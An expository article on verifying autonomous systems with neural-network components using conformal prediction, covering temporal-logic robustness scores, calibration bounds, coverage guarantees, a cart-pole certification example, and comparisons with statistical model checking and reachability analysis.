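# Verifying Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems Before and During Operation with Conformal Prediction

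## What is verified, and how a set of runs yields a guarantee

A learning-enabled autonomous system is a machine that senses, decides and moves on its own, and has at least one part trained on data rather than derived from an engineer's equations. Examples include self-driving cars, warehouse robots and drones that use neural networks. The trained parts are called learning-enabled components. One may find pedestrians in a camera image, another may predict where they will walk, and a third may choose the steering angle. Verifying such a system means establishing, before or during operation, that its behaviour meets a precise requirement.

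Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a set of past runs, recorded or simulated, to compute a bound that a new run will satisfy with a chosen probability. It treats the neural networks as black boxes, so their size does not matter, and most of the arithmetic is sorting a list. Its guarantees are weaker than a proof and depend on the new run coming from the same distribution as the old ones.

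### The system as a loop

Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, write the system as three equations that repeat at every time step t:

- dynamics: zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, uₜ, vₜ)
- sensor: yₜ = p(zₜ, wₜ)
- controller: uₜ = π(y₀, …, yₜ)

The state zₜ is a list of numbers such as position, speed and altitude, and can include the surroundings, such as the positions of other cars. The dynamics f produce the next state from the current one, the control input uₜ and a disturbance vₜ such as a gust of wind. The sensor p turns the state into a measurement yₜ, with some noise wₜ. The controller π takes all measurements so far and returns the next control input. Most of the neural networks are in π, from perception to the final steering command.

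The randomness in this loop comes from the initial state, the disturbances and the sensor noise. Once the controller is fixed, a single draw of all three determines the trajectory z = (z₀, …, z_T), the sequence of states from the first time step to the last. A random run of this system and the probability that it goes wrong are therefore well defined.

The traditional way to verify a program is to check everything it could do. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes model checking as exploring every possible execution of a discrete model and returning either a confirmation or a counterexample. This becomes difficult with neural networks in the loop. If the sensor is a camera, nobody has a usable equation for p, because p would have to map a street scene to pixels. Proving that every input in one set leads to an output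 in another is also NP-hard for a neural network, which means that no known algorithm avoids running times that explode with network size in the worst case. Methods that always reach an answer therefore scale badly. Faster methods replace the true set of outputs with a larger, simpler one, and then often fail to prove true properties. The loop makes this worse because the extra outputs at one time step become part of the input at the next.

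Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call neural network verification an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, their report on the yearly competition for neural network verifiers. One benchmark uses vision transformers, a common type of image network, which its proposers deliberately shrank to two or three layers, and the property to verify concerns pixel changes of at most 1/255. Another benchmark has a network with 138 million parameters, but the task is to show that small pixel changes do not alter the classification of an image, and no moving system is involved. A benchmark for an aircraft that taxis by camera is closer to a real control problem. It has no equation for the camera, so it uses a generative network to produce the camera image from four numbers.

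This difficulty is one of scale. Lindemann and colleagues list smaller closed loops that exhaustive methods have handled, including autonomous race cars, emergency braking and aircraft collision avoidance. For larger systems, they propose replacing the claim about every run with a claim about at least a 1−δ share of runs, where δ is a failure probability that the engineer picks. Such a method requires runs from a simulator or the real machine, but no knowledge of f or p.

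### Before operation and during it

Offline verification takes place before the system operates and concerns all the runs it might make. Online verification, also called runtime monitoring, concerns only the current run. At time t, the states z₀ to zₜ have been observed, and the task is to judge whether the complete run will meet the requirement.

Without a forecast, online monitoring is often inconclusive. An aircraft at 400 ft has not broken a rule to stay above 100 ft, but it still could, so a monitor that considers every possible continuation cannot determine whether the flight will follow the rule. Predictive monitors reach an answer sooner by forecasting the remaining states. They must then account for forecast error, and conformal prediction is one way to do that.

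Lindemann and colleagues use an example to show why a monitor is useful even when the system already has a certificate. If offline verification has certified a system as safe with probability 0.999, up to one run in a thousand may still fail, and the operator can't tell from the certificate which one. An operator whose fleet makes 10,000 runs a day would have to plan for as many as ten failures a day. During operation, the average over all possible runs is of limited use. A monitor can instead assess the current run using observations that weren't available at certification, such as a particular gust or sensor glitch. An online check also has much less to search through, only the continuations of one observed history, so it can use a more detailed model of the system.

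### A requirement as a number

Both kinds of verification need a requirement precise enough to compute with. Signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, is a common language for writing one. It starts with conditions on the state at a single moment, such as "altitude is at least 100 ft", and combines them using "and", "or", "not" and temporal operators. "Always" requires a condition to hold at every moment of an interval, "eventually" requires it to hold at some moment of the interval, and "until" requires one condition to hold up to the moment another becomes true.

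A formula in this logic is true or false of a given trajectory, but it also has a robustness value ρ, which measures by how much the trajectory satisfies or violates it. Take the specification "always stay above 100 ft" and a short descent of five time steps:

| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude (ft) | 400 | 320 | 210 | 140 | 180 |
| Altitude minus 100 | 300 | 220 | 110 | 40 | 80 |

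For "always", the robustness value is the smallest margin at any step, which here is ρ = 40. The aircraft met the specification, and its lowest point was 40 ft above the required altitude. If the altitude at step 3 had been 90 ft, ρ would have been −10 and the flight would have violated the specification, even though the aircraft was high enough at the other four steps.

The remaining operators follow the same pattern. "Eventually" takes the largest margin instead of the smallest, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" flips the sign. A program can compute ρ for a long, nested specification by applying these rules from the inside out. If ρ is above zero, the trajectory satisfies the specification.

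The value of ρ depends only on the recorded time steps, so a dip below 100 ft between two of them does not affect it. It also has no natural unit when a specification mixes quantities. If a formula requires both a minimum altitude and a maximum speed, "and" takes the smaller of a number in feet and a number in feet per second, and which is smaller depends on how the engineer scaled them. The scaling does not affect whether ρ is positive, but it does affect what "40 to spare" means and therefore how runs are ranked, which a conformal bound relies on.

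### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The robustness value reduces a whole run to a single number. What remains is to get from the numbers of past runs to a statement about the next one. The version of conformal prediction that does this most simply is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace back to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. The "split" is between data for training and data for calibration:

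1. Train every learning-enabled component on the training data, and then leave the system alone.
2. Take K further runs that played no part in the training. These form the calibration set.
3. Choose a nonconformity score R, a number that is large when a run is bad or badly predicted, and compute it for each of the K runs.
4. Sort the K scores from smallest to largest.
5. Compute the rank p = ⌈(K+1)(1−δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The calibrated bound C is the score at that rank.

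The guarantee is that the score of a new run will be at most C with probability at least 1−δ.

A natural score for certifying a system is R = −ρ. The minus sign is needed because a large score must indicate a bad run. If the new run's score is at most C, its robustness value ρ is at least −C.

Suppose an engineer has K = 19 calibration flights and chooses δ = 0.1. The rank is ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, so the bound is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores, which is the second worst. If the three flights that came closest to the 100 ft floor had 28, 15 and 4 ft to spare, their scores are −28, −15 and −4, and the bound is −15. The engineer concludes that with probability at least 0.9 the next flight will keep at least 15 ft of margin, staying at 115 ft or higher.

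If the worst flight had dropped to 80 ft, 20 ft below the floor, its score would be 20, still the largest of the 19. The 18th smallest score would still be −15, so the conclusion would not change. A set of runs can therefore yield a certificate at δ = 0.1 even when one of them violates the floor. An engineer who finds this unacceptable should choose a smaller δ. At δ = 0.05 the rank becomes 19, so the bound is the worst score, and with the 80 ft flight in the set there is no certificate.

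### Why the rank works

The guarantee follows from ranking the new score together with the K calibration scores, K+1 scores in all. If all the runs come from the same source and their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to K+1, so the chance that it is among the p smallest is p/(K+1). Since p is (K+1)(1−δ) rounded up, this chance is at least 1−δ.

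The engineer computes C from the K calibration scores alone, before the new score exists, so C must still be related to the new score's rank among all K+1 scores. If the new score is larger than C, at least p calibration scores lie below it, so its rank is at least p+1. If it is at most C, at most p−1 calibration scores lie strictly below it, so it is among the p smallest. The new score is therefore at most C exactly when it is among the p smallest of all K+1, which has the probability given above. Ties between scores can only raise this probability.

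In the example, the probability is 18/20, or exactly 0.9. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) gives this probability as the rank divided by one more than the number of calibration scores. Without ties, the probability exceeds 1−δ by at most 1/(K+1), so the method is only slightly conservative.

The "+1" in the rank is easy to overlook, but without it the bound can fall short of the required probability. With K = 20 and δ = 0.1, a plain 90th percentile would be the 18th smallest of 20 scores, and a new score would fall at or below it with probability 18/21, or about 0.86. The correct rank is ⌈21 × 0.9⌉ = 19, which gives 19/21, or about 0.905. Lindemann and colleagues present the correction as adding one imaginary run with an infinite score to the calibration set. This run represents the one that has not happened yet and gives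 it the worst possible score. With too few runs (fewer than nine at δ = 0.1), the rank falls on the imaginary run, so C is infinite and the bound is valid but useless.

The argument does not depend on the shape of the distribution, the architecture of the network or the quality of its training. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds even when the model fits the data extremely poorly. A bad controller or predictor makes C larger. The calibration flights of a bad controller will have low or negative margins, so C will be positive and the guarantee, though true, will not help the engineer.

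### What the probability averages over

The 0.9 in the example is a probability over the draw of both the 19 calibration flights and the new flight, so it does not mean that 90% of future flights will stay above 115 ft. If 1,000 engineers with the same aircraft each made 19 calibration flights, computed a bound and then made one more flight, the bound would hold for about 900 of them, provided no scores tie. This property is called marginal coverage. Lindemann and colleagues test it this way in their simulations, with new calibration runs in every repetition.

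An engineer has only one calibration set. If those 19 flights happened to take place under easy conditions, the bound is too optimistic for every later flight that relies on it, so the bound's failures are not independent. Under a stronger guarantee, calibration-conditional coverage, the bound holds for at least a 1−δ share of new runs, with a separate confidence 1−β over the draw of the calibration set.

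Marginal coverage also averages over kinds of runs. Suppose four flights in five take place in calm air, where the bound holds 97.5% of the time, and one in five takes place in gusty air, where it holds 60% of the time. The overall coverage is 0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a 90% guarantee is met even though the bound fails on 40% of gusty flights. Lindemann and colleagues note that 1−δ coverage cannot be guaranteed for every possible condition separately without further assumptions. It becomes feasible when there are only finitely many conditions to distinguish.

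The guarantee depends on each rank being equally likely, and that step of the proof requires exchangeability. Random quantities are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Informally, someone given the K+1 scores in shuffled order should have no way to tell which belongs to the new run. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. So are runs picked at random, without replacement, from a fixed archive, even though these are not independent. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) states the theorem for independent draws and notes that exchangeability suffices.

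*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) introduces the coverage guarantee as one "without assumptions on the data distribution". The guarantee does hold for any shape of distribution, but the distribution must be the same in calibration and operation. If the 19 flights come from a simulator and the 20th takes place in real air, the new score may well be systematically higher than the others. It is then no longer equally likely to take each rank, and the figure of 0.9 is no longer justified. Such a difference between calibration and operation is called a distribution shift, and it is probably the main worry for anyone who wants to use these methods outside a simulator.

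Exchangeability can also fail when the weather stays the same. The flights used to train a controller are not exchangeable with new ones, because training fits the controller to those flights and their scores tend to be too good. The same problem arises if an engineer sees a disappointing C, retunes the controller and recomputes C on the same 19 flights, because the retuning has used those flights as training data. The engineer needs a fresh calibration set for the retuned controller.

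Time steps within one flight are not exchangeable either, since the altitude at each step depends on the altitude just before. Calibration therefore uses whole runs, each with a single score. Methods that adjust a bound at each step during operation, without assuming exchangeability, can offer long-run coverage, a guarantee about the fraction of time steps on which the bound holds.

### A certificate or a threshold

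Engineers use calibration data for two purposes, and the same formula for C serves both.

One use of conformal prediction is to certify a system before it operates. The score is R = −ρ, and the system passes if C is below zero, because a new run then has positive robustness with probability at least 1−δ. The test gives a single result for the whole system. If C is zero or above, the test is inconclusive and does not show that the system is unsafe.

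The exact wording of this guarantee matters because the decision to certify depends on the same random calibration set as the bound. Lindemann and colleagues state that the event "if C is below zero, then the new run satisfies the specification" has probability at least 1−δ. Equivalently, the probability that a system is certified and then violates the specification on the next run is at most δ. For δ = 0.1, this does not mean that a certified system succeeds in 90% of its runs.

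With K = 19 and δ = 0.1, an aircraft passes the test if at least 18 of its 19 flights stay above the floor. An aircraft that drops below the floor in 15% of its flights passes about one time in five. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the chance that the aircraft is certified and then violates the specification is about 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, which is below δ. An aircraft that violates the specification in half of its flights would pass about once in 26,000 attempts. The test is therefore good at rejecting very unsafe systems, but with so few runs it is not very good at distinguishing a system that satisfies the specification in 85% of flights from one that does so in 90%.

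The other purpose is to set the threshold of a monitor that runs online. For each calibration run, a predictor takes the states up to time t and forecasts the rest, and the engineer computes the robustness values of the forecast and the actual run. The score is the first value minus the second, so it is large when the forecast was too optimistic. Suppose C is 35 ft. During a new flight, the monitor forecasts the remaining states, computes the forecast's robustness value and subtracts 35 ft to get a lower bound. A forecast value of 60 ft gives a lower bound of 25 ft, so the flight continues, while a value of 20 ft gives −15 ft, which is grounds for an alarm. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* describes a related monitor, which takes the worst robustness value over a set of plausible futures and switches to a safety override when that value is negative.

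The engineer calibrates such a monitor offline, and C stays fixed during the flight. The verdict varies with the forecast, which differs from run to run, so a monitor can be useful even on a system that could not be certified. But its guarantee is also marginal, and it covers only a check at the one time t used in calibration. A monitor that checks at every time step needs a bound that holds for all the checks together.

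The guarantee also limits missed failures, though less than one might hope. If a run violates the specification and the monitor raised no alarm, the lower bound was above zero while the true value was not. The bound therefore failed, which happens with probability at most δ. If δ = 0.1 and the system violates its specification in 5% of runs, the monitor could miss every violation and the guarantee would still hold. The guarantee is useful against missed failures only if δ is well below the rate at which the system fails.

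## Certifying a neural cart-pole controller before deployment

In the cart-pole problem, a standard exercise in control engineering, a controller pushes a cart left and right to balance a pole hinged to its top. Lindemann and colleagues use it to demonstrate an offline certification from start to finish. They trained a neural network controller in OpenAI Gym, a library of simulated control problems. At each step, the network receives the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, then chooses whether to push the cart left or right.

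The specification requires the pole to stay within 0.2 of upright and the cart within 4.5 of the origin at every step from 0 to 228. Gym measures angles in radians, so 0.2 is about 11.5°. The robustness value is the smallest margin at any step:

ρ = minₜ min(0.2 − |angleₜ|, 4.5 − |positionₜ|)

The score is R = −ρ and the failure probability is δ = 0.05. The simulator draws each of the four numbers in the starting state uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05. Lindemann and colleagues describe no other randomness, so the probability in the guarantee is over the starting states of both the calibration runs and the new run. This is close to the easiest case for certification because there is no camera, sensor noise or wind.

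They tried calibration sets of 100, 300 and 500 runs. They repeated the procedure 500 times for each size, with fresh calibration runs and one new test run each time.

| K | Rank of C | Coverage in theory | Coverage observed | Average C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 | 0.9505 | 0.950 | −0.11283 |
| 300 | 286 | 0.9502 | 0.956 | −0.11283 |
| 500 | 476 | 0.9501 | 0.952 | −0.11277 |

With 500 repetitions, the observed coverage has a standard error of about 0.01, so all three values agree with the theory. The average bound C hardly changes with K because each calibration set is used to estimate the same quantity, the score that 95% of runs stay below. Extra runs make C vary less from one calibration set to the next.

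A bound of −0.113 means that, with probability at least 0.95, a new run satisfies the specification with a margin of at least 0.113. In such a run, the pole stays within 0.087 radians (about 5°) of upright, while the specification allows 11.5°.

The result is much less informative about the cart. The angle margin cannot exceed 0.2, so the position affects ρ only when the cart is more than 4.3 from the origin. A controller that let the cart drift to 4.2 in every run would get the same bound as one that kept it centred. An engineer who cares about drift could divide each margin by its limit before taking the minimum.

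### How often a bad controller passes

Lindemann and colleagues conclude that the system satisfies the specification with confidence of at least 1−δ. The guarantee is marginal, so this particular controller could still fail in more than 5% of runs.

With K = 100, the bound is the 96th smallest score, so a controller passes if at most four of the 100 runs violate the specification. The binomial distribution gives the chance of passing for any true failure rate. The last column is for a stricter rule that allows no violations.

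| True failure rate | Passes with at most 4 violations in 100 | Passes with 0 violations in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.7% | 36.6% |
| 2% | 94.9% | 13.3% |
| 5% | 43.6% | 0.6% |
| 6% | 27.7% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 0.003% |

A controller that fails in 6% of its runs therefore passes about 28% of the time. The marginal guarantee permits this, as it did for the aircraft that failed in 15% of its flights. But if an office received only such controllers, it would certify about 28 out of 100, and every certificate would be wrong if read as "fails in at most 5% of runs".

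Repeated attempts make this worse. If a developer retries after each failure, the 6% controller has an 80% chance of passing within five attempts, even though each attempt uses 100 fresh runs and follows the rules on its own.

### Coverage for one calibration set

*Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) notes that a bound's coverage varies from one set of calibration runs to another but is fixed once calibration is complete. The engineer can't observe this coverage, but its exact distribution is known if the runs are independent and the scores have no ties.

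To see why, we can replace each score with the share of all possible runs that score no higher. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that this lets us treat the scores as uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, because conformal prediction uses only their ranks. The coverage of C is then the p-th smallest of K uniform random numbers, where p is the rank of C, so it follows a beta distribution with parameters p and K+1−p.

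For K = 100, the beta distribution of coverage has parameters 96 and 5, a mean of 0.950, and a standard deviation of 0.021. About 44% of calibration sets produce a bound whose coverage is below 0.95, and about 2.4% produce one below 0.90. With K = 500, the standard deviation falls to about 0.010, but about 47% of calibration sets still fall short of 0.95, so more data makes the shortfall smaller but not less frequent. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) likewise distinguishes the distribution's mean, which is all the marginal guarantee controls, from its lower tail, which determines how often an engineer draws a bad calibration set.

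Calibration-conditional coverage addresses that tail with a separate confidence level, 1−β, over the calibration draw. The only change to the method is that C must come from a higher rank. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives more than one way to calculate how much higher, and the choice matters a great deal in practice.

The simplest correction, which Lindemann and colleagues present as their main one, takes the quantile at level

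1 − δ + √(ln(1/β) / 2K)

instead of 1−δ. The extra term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far the average of K independent bounded numbers is likely to stray from its expected value. For δ = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the corrected rank exceeds the number of calibration runs until K reaches 961, so with fewer runs C is infinite. None of the three calibration sets in the cart-pole study would have been large enough. Even at 95% confidence the correction needs more than 600 runs.

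Vovk calls this version "somewhat crude" and also gives an exact one. Suppose C is the score at rank K−k, so that k calibration scores lie above it. Its coverage falls short of 1−δ only if at most k of the K runs came from the worst δ share of all runs. The number of such runs is binomial, so the engineer picks the largest k for which

P(Binomial(K, δ) ≤ k) ≤ β

and takes C at rank K−k. With k = 0 the condition is (1−δ)ᴷ ≤ β. For δ = 0.05 and β = 0.01, this gives 0.95ᴷ ≤ 0.01, which first holds at K = 90. Ninety runs without a violation therefore support the claim that the controller satisfies the specification in at least 95% of runs, with 99% confidence. The Hoeffding version needs 961 clean runs for the same claim, while the exact rule would tolerate about 30 violations in a set of that size.

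Lindemann and colleagues also list a correction that Vovk derived for small δ. In the form they give, it needs a little over 500 runs here. They mention the exact version too, but say that all their algorithms can be adapted using the Hoeffding version. An engineer would do better to use the exact version, which takes a few lines of code.

The rule is much older than conformal prediction. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, traces it to the statistician Samuel Wilks, who in 1941 used ranked samples to construct intervals that contain a stated share of a population with a stated confidence. Hulsman also shows how to convert between this kind of guarantee and marginal coverage. The 90-run rule, for example, has marginal coverage of 90/91, or about 98.9%. Conversely, a marginal bound from the study's 500 runs covers about 92.5% of new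 runs with 99% confidence.

The stricter guarantee makes good controllers fail the test more often. With 90 runs and no violations allowed, a controller that fails in 1% of runs passes the test only 40% of the time. Allowing up to four violations at the same δ and β requires 229 runs, but the same controller then passes 92% of the time.

### Counting violations instead

An engineer who only wants to know how often a controller fails could drop the robustness values and count violations. Statistical model checking, an older family of methods, does this by sampling runs, marking each as satisfying or violating the specification, and either estimating the probability of satisfaction or testing it against a threshold.

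The Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard tool in statistical model checking, is computed directly from the binomial distribution. After 90 runs without a failure, it bounds the failure rate at just under 5% with 99% confidence, the same result as the exact conformal rule. The tenfold gap between 90 and 961 runs is therefore due to Hoeffding's inequality, and conformal prediction itself is no less efficient here than statistical model checking.

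The two methods differ once violations occur. Conformal prediction sets in advance how many violations it allows, so a controller that exceeds that number gets an inconclusive result. The Clopper–Pearson bound is calculated from the number observed. With four violations in 100 runs, the marginal conformal rule accepts the controller at δ = 0.05, but the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate is about 11.2% at 99% confidence.

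Statistical model checking can also save runs by stopping early. In a sequential probability ratio test, the engineer chooses an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one, updates their relative likelihood after every run, and stops when the evidence is strong enough to favor one. If the acceptable rate is 1%, the unacceptable rate is 5%, and the risk of each kind of error is 1%, a controller with no violations passes after 112 runs, and each violation adds about 39 more. A controller that fails one run in five typically fails the test after about 20 runs.

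Stopping early requires a statistical test designed for it. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) recommends Clopper–Pearson for estimating probabilities, but warns against recomputing the interval after every run and stopping once it is narrow enough, because the stopping time then depends on the results and the interval loses its stated confidence. A conformal certificate also loses its stated confidence if an engineer keeps adding calibration runs until C drops below zero.

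### What the margin adds

Conformal prediction adds little to a binomial bound if the result is only pass or fail. Its advantage is that C is also a margin. A controller that keeps the pole within 5° and one that lets it reach 11° in every run both pass every run, and only their robustness values differ. Lindemann and colleagues call this the main difference between their approach and statistical model checking.

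The margin also gives some protection against an unlucky calibration set. If C = −0.113 covers only 92% of runs instead of 95%, the other 8% have a margin below 0.113, but many or all of them may still satisfy the specification. With 500 calibration runs, an engineer can claim with 99% confidence that the margin bound holds for at least about 92.5% of new runs. If none of those 500 runs violated the specification, the engineer can also use the Clopper–Pearson bound to claim, at the same confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 0.9%.

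A single C bounds only one quantile of the distribution, so it doesn't show how bad the runs beyond it are. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) criticises conformal bounds for this and instead bounds the whole distribution of a robot's performance, using a tighter version of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. The standard version limits the gap between the observed and true distributions at every value simultaneously, so an engineer may choose the margin of interest after seeing the data. Its correction term is the same √(ln(1/β)/2K) as before, so it needs just as many runs.

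### Tuning on the calibration runs

All these guarantees assume that the controller was final before the calibration runs began. Scenario optimization, a method from control theory, covers the case where an engineer uses the same runs both to choose a design and to certify it. It samples situations, turns each into a constraint and finds the best design that satisfies all the constraints, or all but a few that it discards. It then bounds the probability that the design violates the constraint from a new situation.

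O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, show that the conformal bound is the simplest case of scenario optimization. The only design variable is the bound C, which should be as small as possible, and each of the K calibration runs adds the constraint that C be at least as large as its score. If the r largest scores are discarded, the solution is the largest remaining score. The expected probability that a new score exceeds it is (r+1)/(K+1), which for four discarded scores out of 100 is 5/101, or just under 0.05. Their analysis also recovers the beta distribution.

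In convex problems with d design variables and no discarded runs, the expected violation probability is at most d/(K+1). Tuning ten parameters on K = 199 runs therefore gives a bound of 5%, compared with 0.5% for a single parameter. This shows how much tuning weakens the guarantee, but the bound doesn't apply to training a neural network, which is not a convex problem. For a network, using a fresh calibration set is simpler.

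O'Sullivan and colleagues also stress that the engineer must fix the number of discarded runs before seeing the runs. They fault an earlier attempt to connect the two methods for choosing that number afterwards. A follow-up of the same name, *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026), extends the conformal reading to more general design procedures that discard samples. It describes this contribution as mainly an interpretation rather than a stronger bound.

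### When every run needs a real robot

A simulator can produce 90 or 961 cart-pole runs with little effort. Many learned robot policies (controllers that map camera images to movements, often trained on human demonstrations) have no accurate simulator, so someone has to reset the scene by hand after every trial. Vincent and colleagues note that researchers commonly evaluate such policies with fewer than 50 trials.

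Some recent work uses far fewer trials. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which generates robot policies automatically, reports success rates from ten independent trials per method and task, and lists the 95% confidence interval for every possible number of successes. The interval is 0.72 to 1.00 for ten successes and 0.24 to 0.76 for five. After ten successes, the marginal conformal rule would certify the policy at δ = 1/11, which sounds like 91% reliability, but the confidence interval is a better guide to what ten trials can establish about one policy.

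Comparing two policies takes even more data. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning-based robotics, telling a success rate of 0.6 from one of 0.7 requires about 356 independent trials per policy, at 5% significance and 80% power. The survey adds that robot trials may not be independent, because they share a setup, an operator or a stretch of continuous operation. Correlated trials carry less information than the same number of independent ones, so a confidence bound that assumes independence will be too narrow.

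Researchers have responded mainly by finding ways to get tighter bounds from the same number of trials. Vincent and colleagues revive a rarely used refinement of the Clopper–Pearson bound that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. This makes the bound as tight as possible at the chosen confidence, but two people with identical results will report slightly different bounds. They also advise recording the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting conditions before testing begins.

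Sequential tests are the other main approach. *Physical AI* describes one that compares policies using 10 to 50 trials and needs up to 32% fewer trials than equally reliable alternatives. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to measures richer than success or failure, and finds in simulated and real evaluations that they reduce the number of trials needed. This finding supports recording margins. *AnyRank* (2026) applies sequential testing to ranking policies.

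### Very rare failures

No refinement removes the basic dependence on the number of runs. The conformal bound is finite only if its rank is at most K, so (K+1)(1−δ) ≤ K. Multiplying out and collecting the terms in K gives 1−δ ≤ Kδ, or

K ≥ (1−δ)/δ

With this minimum number of runs, C is the worst calibration score, so a single violation prevents certification. The test is also weak, because a controller whose failure rate is exactly δ passes about 37% of the time when δ is small. Reaching 99% confidence takes between four and five times as many runs without a violation under the exact rule, and far more under Hoeffding's inequality.

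| δ | Minimum K, marginal | Clean runs for 99% confidence, exact | The same with Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 90 | 961 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 459 | about 23,000 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 4,603 | about 2.3 million |
| 0.000001 | 999,999 | about 4.6 million | about 2.3 trillion |

Certifying a failure rate of one in a million would take almost nine years of continuous one-minute runs on a single machine, and one violation would invalidate the result. A fast simulator takes less time, but the certificate then applies only to the simulator.

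If every cart-pole run keeps the pole well inside its limit, failures are probably much rarer than 5%. Conformal prediction can't use that margin to quantify how much rarer, because it relies on the ranks of the scores, which contain no information about scores beyond the worst one observed. Extrapolating requires an assumption about the shape of the tail, and the method's main attraction was that it avoided such assumptions. *Scalable and Risk-Aware Verification of Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cleaveland, 2024) instead bounds risk metrics, which summarise how bad the tail of a system's performance is. These give a fuller picture than a single quantile, though they also rely on sampled runs.

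Statistical model checking has two techniques for producing rare failures more often. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and then gives the resulting failures less weight. Importance splitting divides the path to a failure into stages, such as the pole passing 3°, then 6°, then 9°, and starts many new runs from each stage that a run reaches. Both can estimate small probabilities with far fewer runs than plain sampling, but they need a simulator whose randomness the engineer can control or whose runs can restart midway.

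## Bounding the errors of a perception network and verifying the rest exhaustively

The cart-pole controller received the exact position and angle from the simulator. A real machine usually has to estimate its state from a camera or LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The network that makes this estimate is the hardest part of the loop to verify exhaustively. The rest is often much easier, because engineers have equations for how a car moves and the controller may be a formula or a very small network. The cart-pole certificate did not use this knowledge.

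*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to bound the perception network's error, then exhaustively checks the known dynamics and controller against every error within that bound.

### The case for each method

An exhaustive proof covers every behaviour of a model, however rare, so its guarantee has no failure probability δ. But the proof carries over to the real system only if the model is accurate, and Geng and colleagues see problems with each way of modelling a sensor. Equations for an ideal camera or for laser rays are tractable but miss effects such as reflected rays. Pixel-level verification with a generative network, as in the aircraft taxiing benchmark, scales badly in a closed loop, and it is doubtful whether the generated images represent real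 ones.

Statistical verification needs no camera model because the recorded runs already include blur and reflections. But those runs may not include rare failures, and the guarantee applies only to their mix of starting states and disturbances. An exhaustive proof, by contrast, holds for every starting state in its range.

### From a component to the system

Lindemann and colleagues give an example of how the two can work together. A robot must pass within 0.6 of each of two places with probability at least 0.95, but a noisy sensor reports where those places are. The score for each calibration sample is the larger of the two sensor errors. From these scores, conformal prediction computes a bound C such that both errors are at most C with probability at least 0.95. The planner then steers the robot to within 0.6 − C of the reported positions, so the robot passes within 0.6 of the true positions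 whenever both errors are at most C.

This argument bounds the perception network's errors statistically, then verifies the rest of the system by deduction. Only the statistical bound can fail, so the guarantee for the whole system has the same failure probability as the bound.

When several components each have an error bound, the system guarantee can fail only if at least one of those bounds fails. By the union bound, the probability of that is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities, even if the failures are not independent. For example, a perception bound with δ = 0.03 and a pedestrian-prediction bound with δ = 0.02 together support a system guarantee with δ = 0.05.

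Each component bound has to hold for the whole run. If a network's error stays within C on 99% of images, the union bound over 100 images only guarantees that the failure probability is at most 1, which is true of any probability. If the errors were independent, only about 37% of 100-image runs would stay within the bound throughout.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie et al., 2025) starts from a guarantee for each observation. The perception component returns a set of states that contains the true state with a chosen probability, and a "shield" uses these sets to restrict which actions the agent may take. The paper illustrates the method on a system that guides aircraft along taxiways. A guarantee for each observation suits a decision about the next action, but a claim about a whole taxi run must account for every observation in that run.

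### Computing every reachable state

Geng and colleagues write the loop as follows, in the notation used so far:

- dynamics: zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, uₜ)
- perception: ŝₜ = g(zₜ) + eₜ
- controller: uₜ = h(ŝₜ)

Here g(zₜ) is the quantity the controller needs (such as the car's position), ŝₜ is the network's estimate of it, and eₜ is the perception error. The error replaces the camera and the network in the equations.

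Reachability analysis starts from a set of initial states and computes a set containing every state the system could reach in one step with any error within the bound. It repeats this for each step. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the model cannot reach one.

A looser bound on the perception error produces larger reachable sets. For example, suppose a cart starts at most 0.2 m from a target. At each step it moves toward the target by half its estimated distance, and the estimate is off by at most 0.1 m. The largest possible distance falls to 0.15 m after one step and 0.125 m after two, and approaches 0.1 m. With an error bound of 0.02 m, it would approach 0.02 m.

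The computation can also loosen the bound. If it did not account for how the correction depends on the position, it would allow a cart at 0.2 m to move another 0.15 m outwards and give a bound of 0.35 m. Verisig, the tool that Geng and colleagues use, limits this loosening with Taylor models. A Taylor model consists of a polynomial, which preserves how quantities depend on each other, and an interval that covers the polynomial's error.

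### A separate bound for each region

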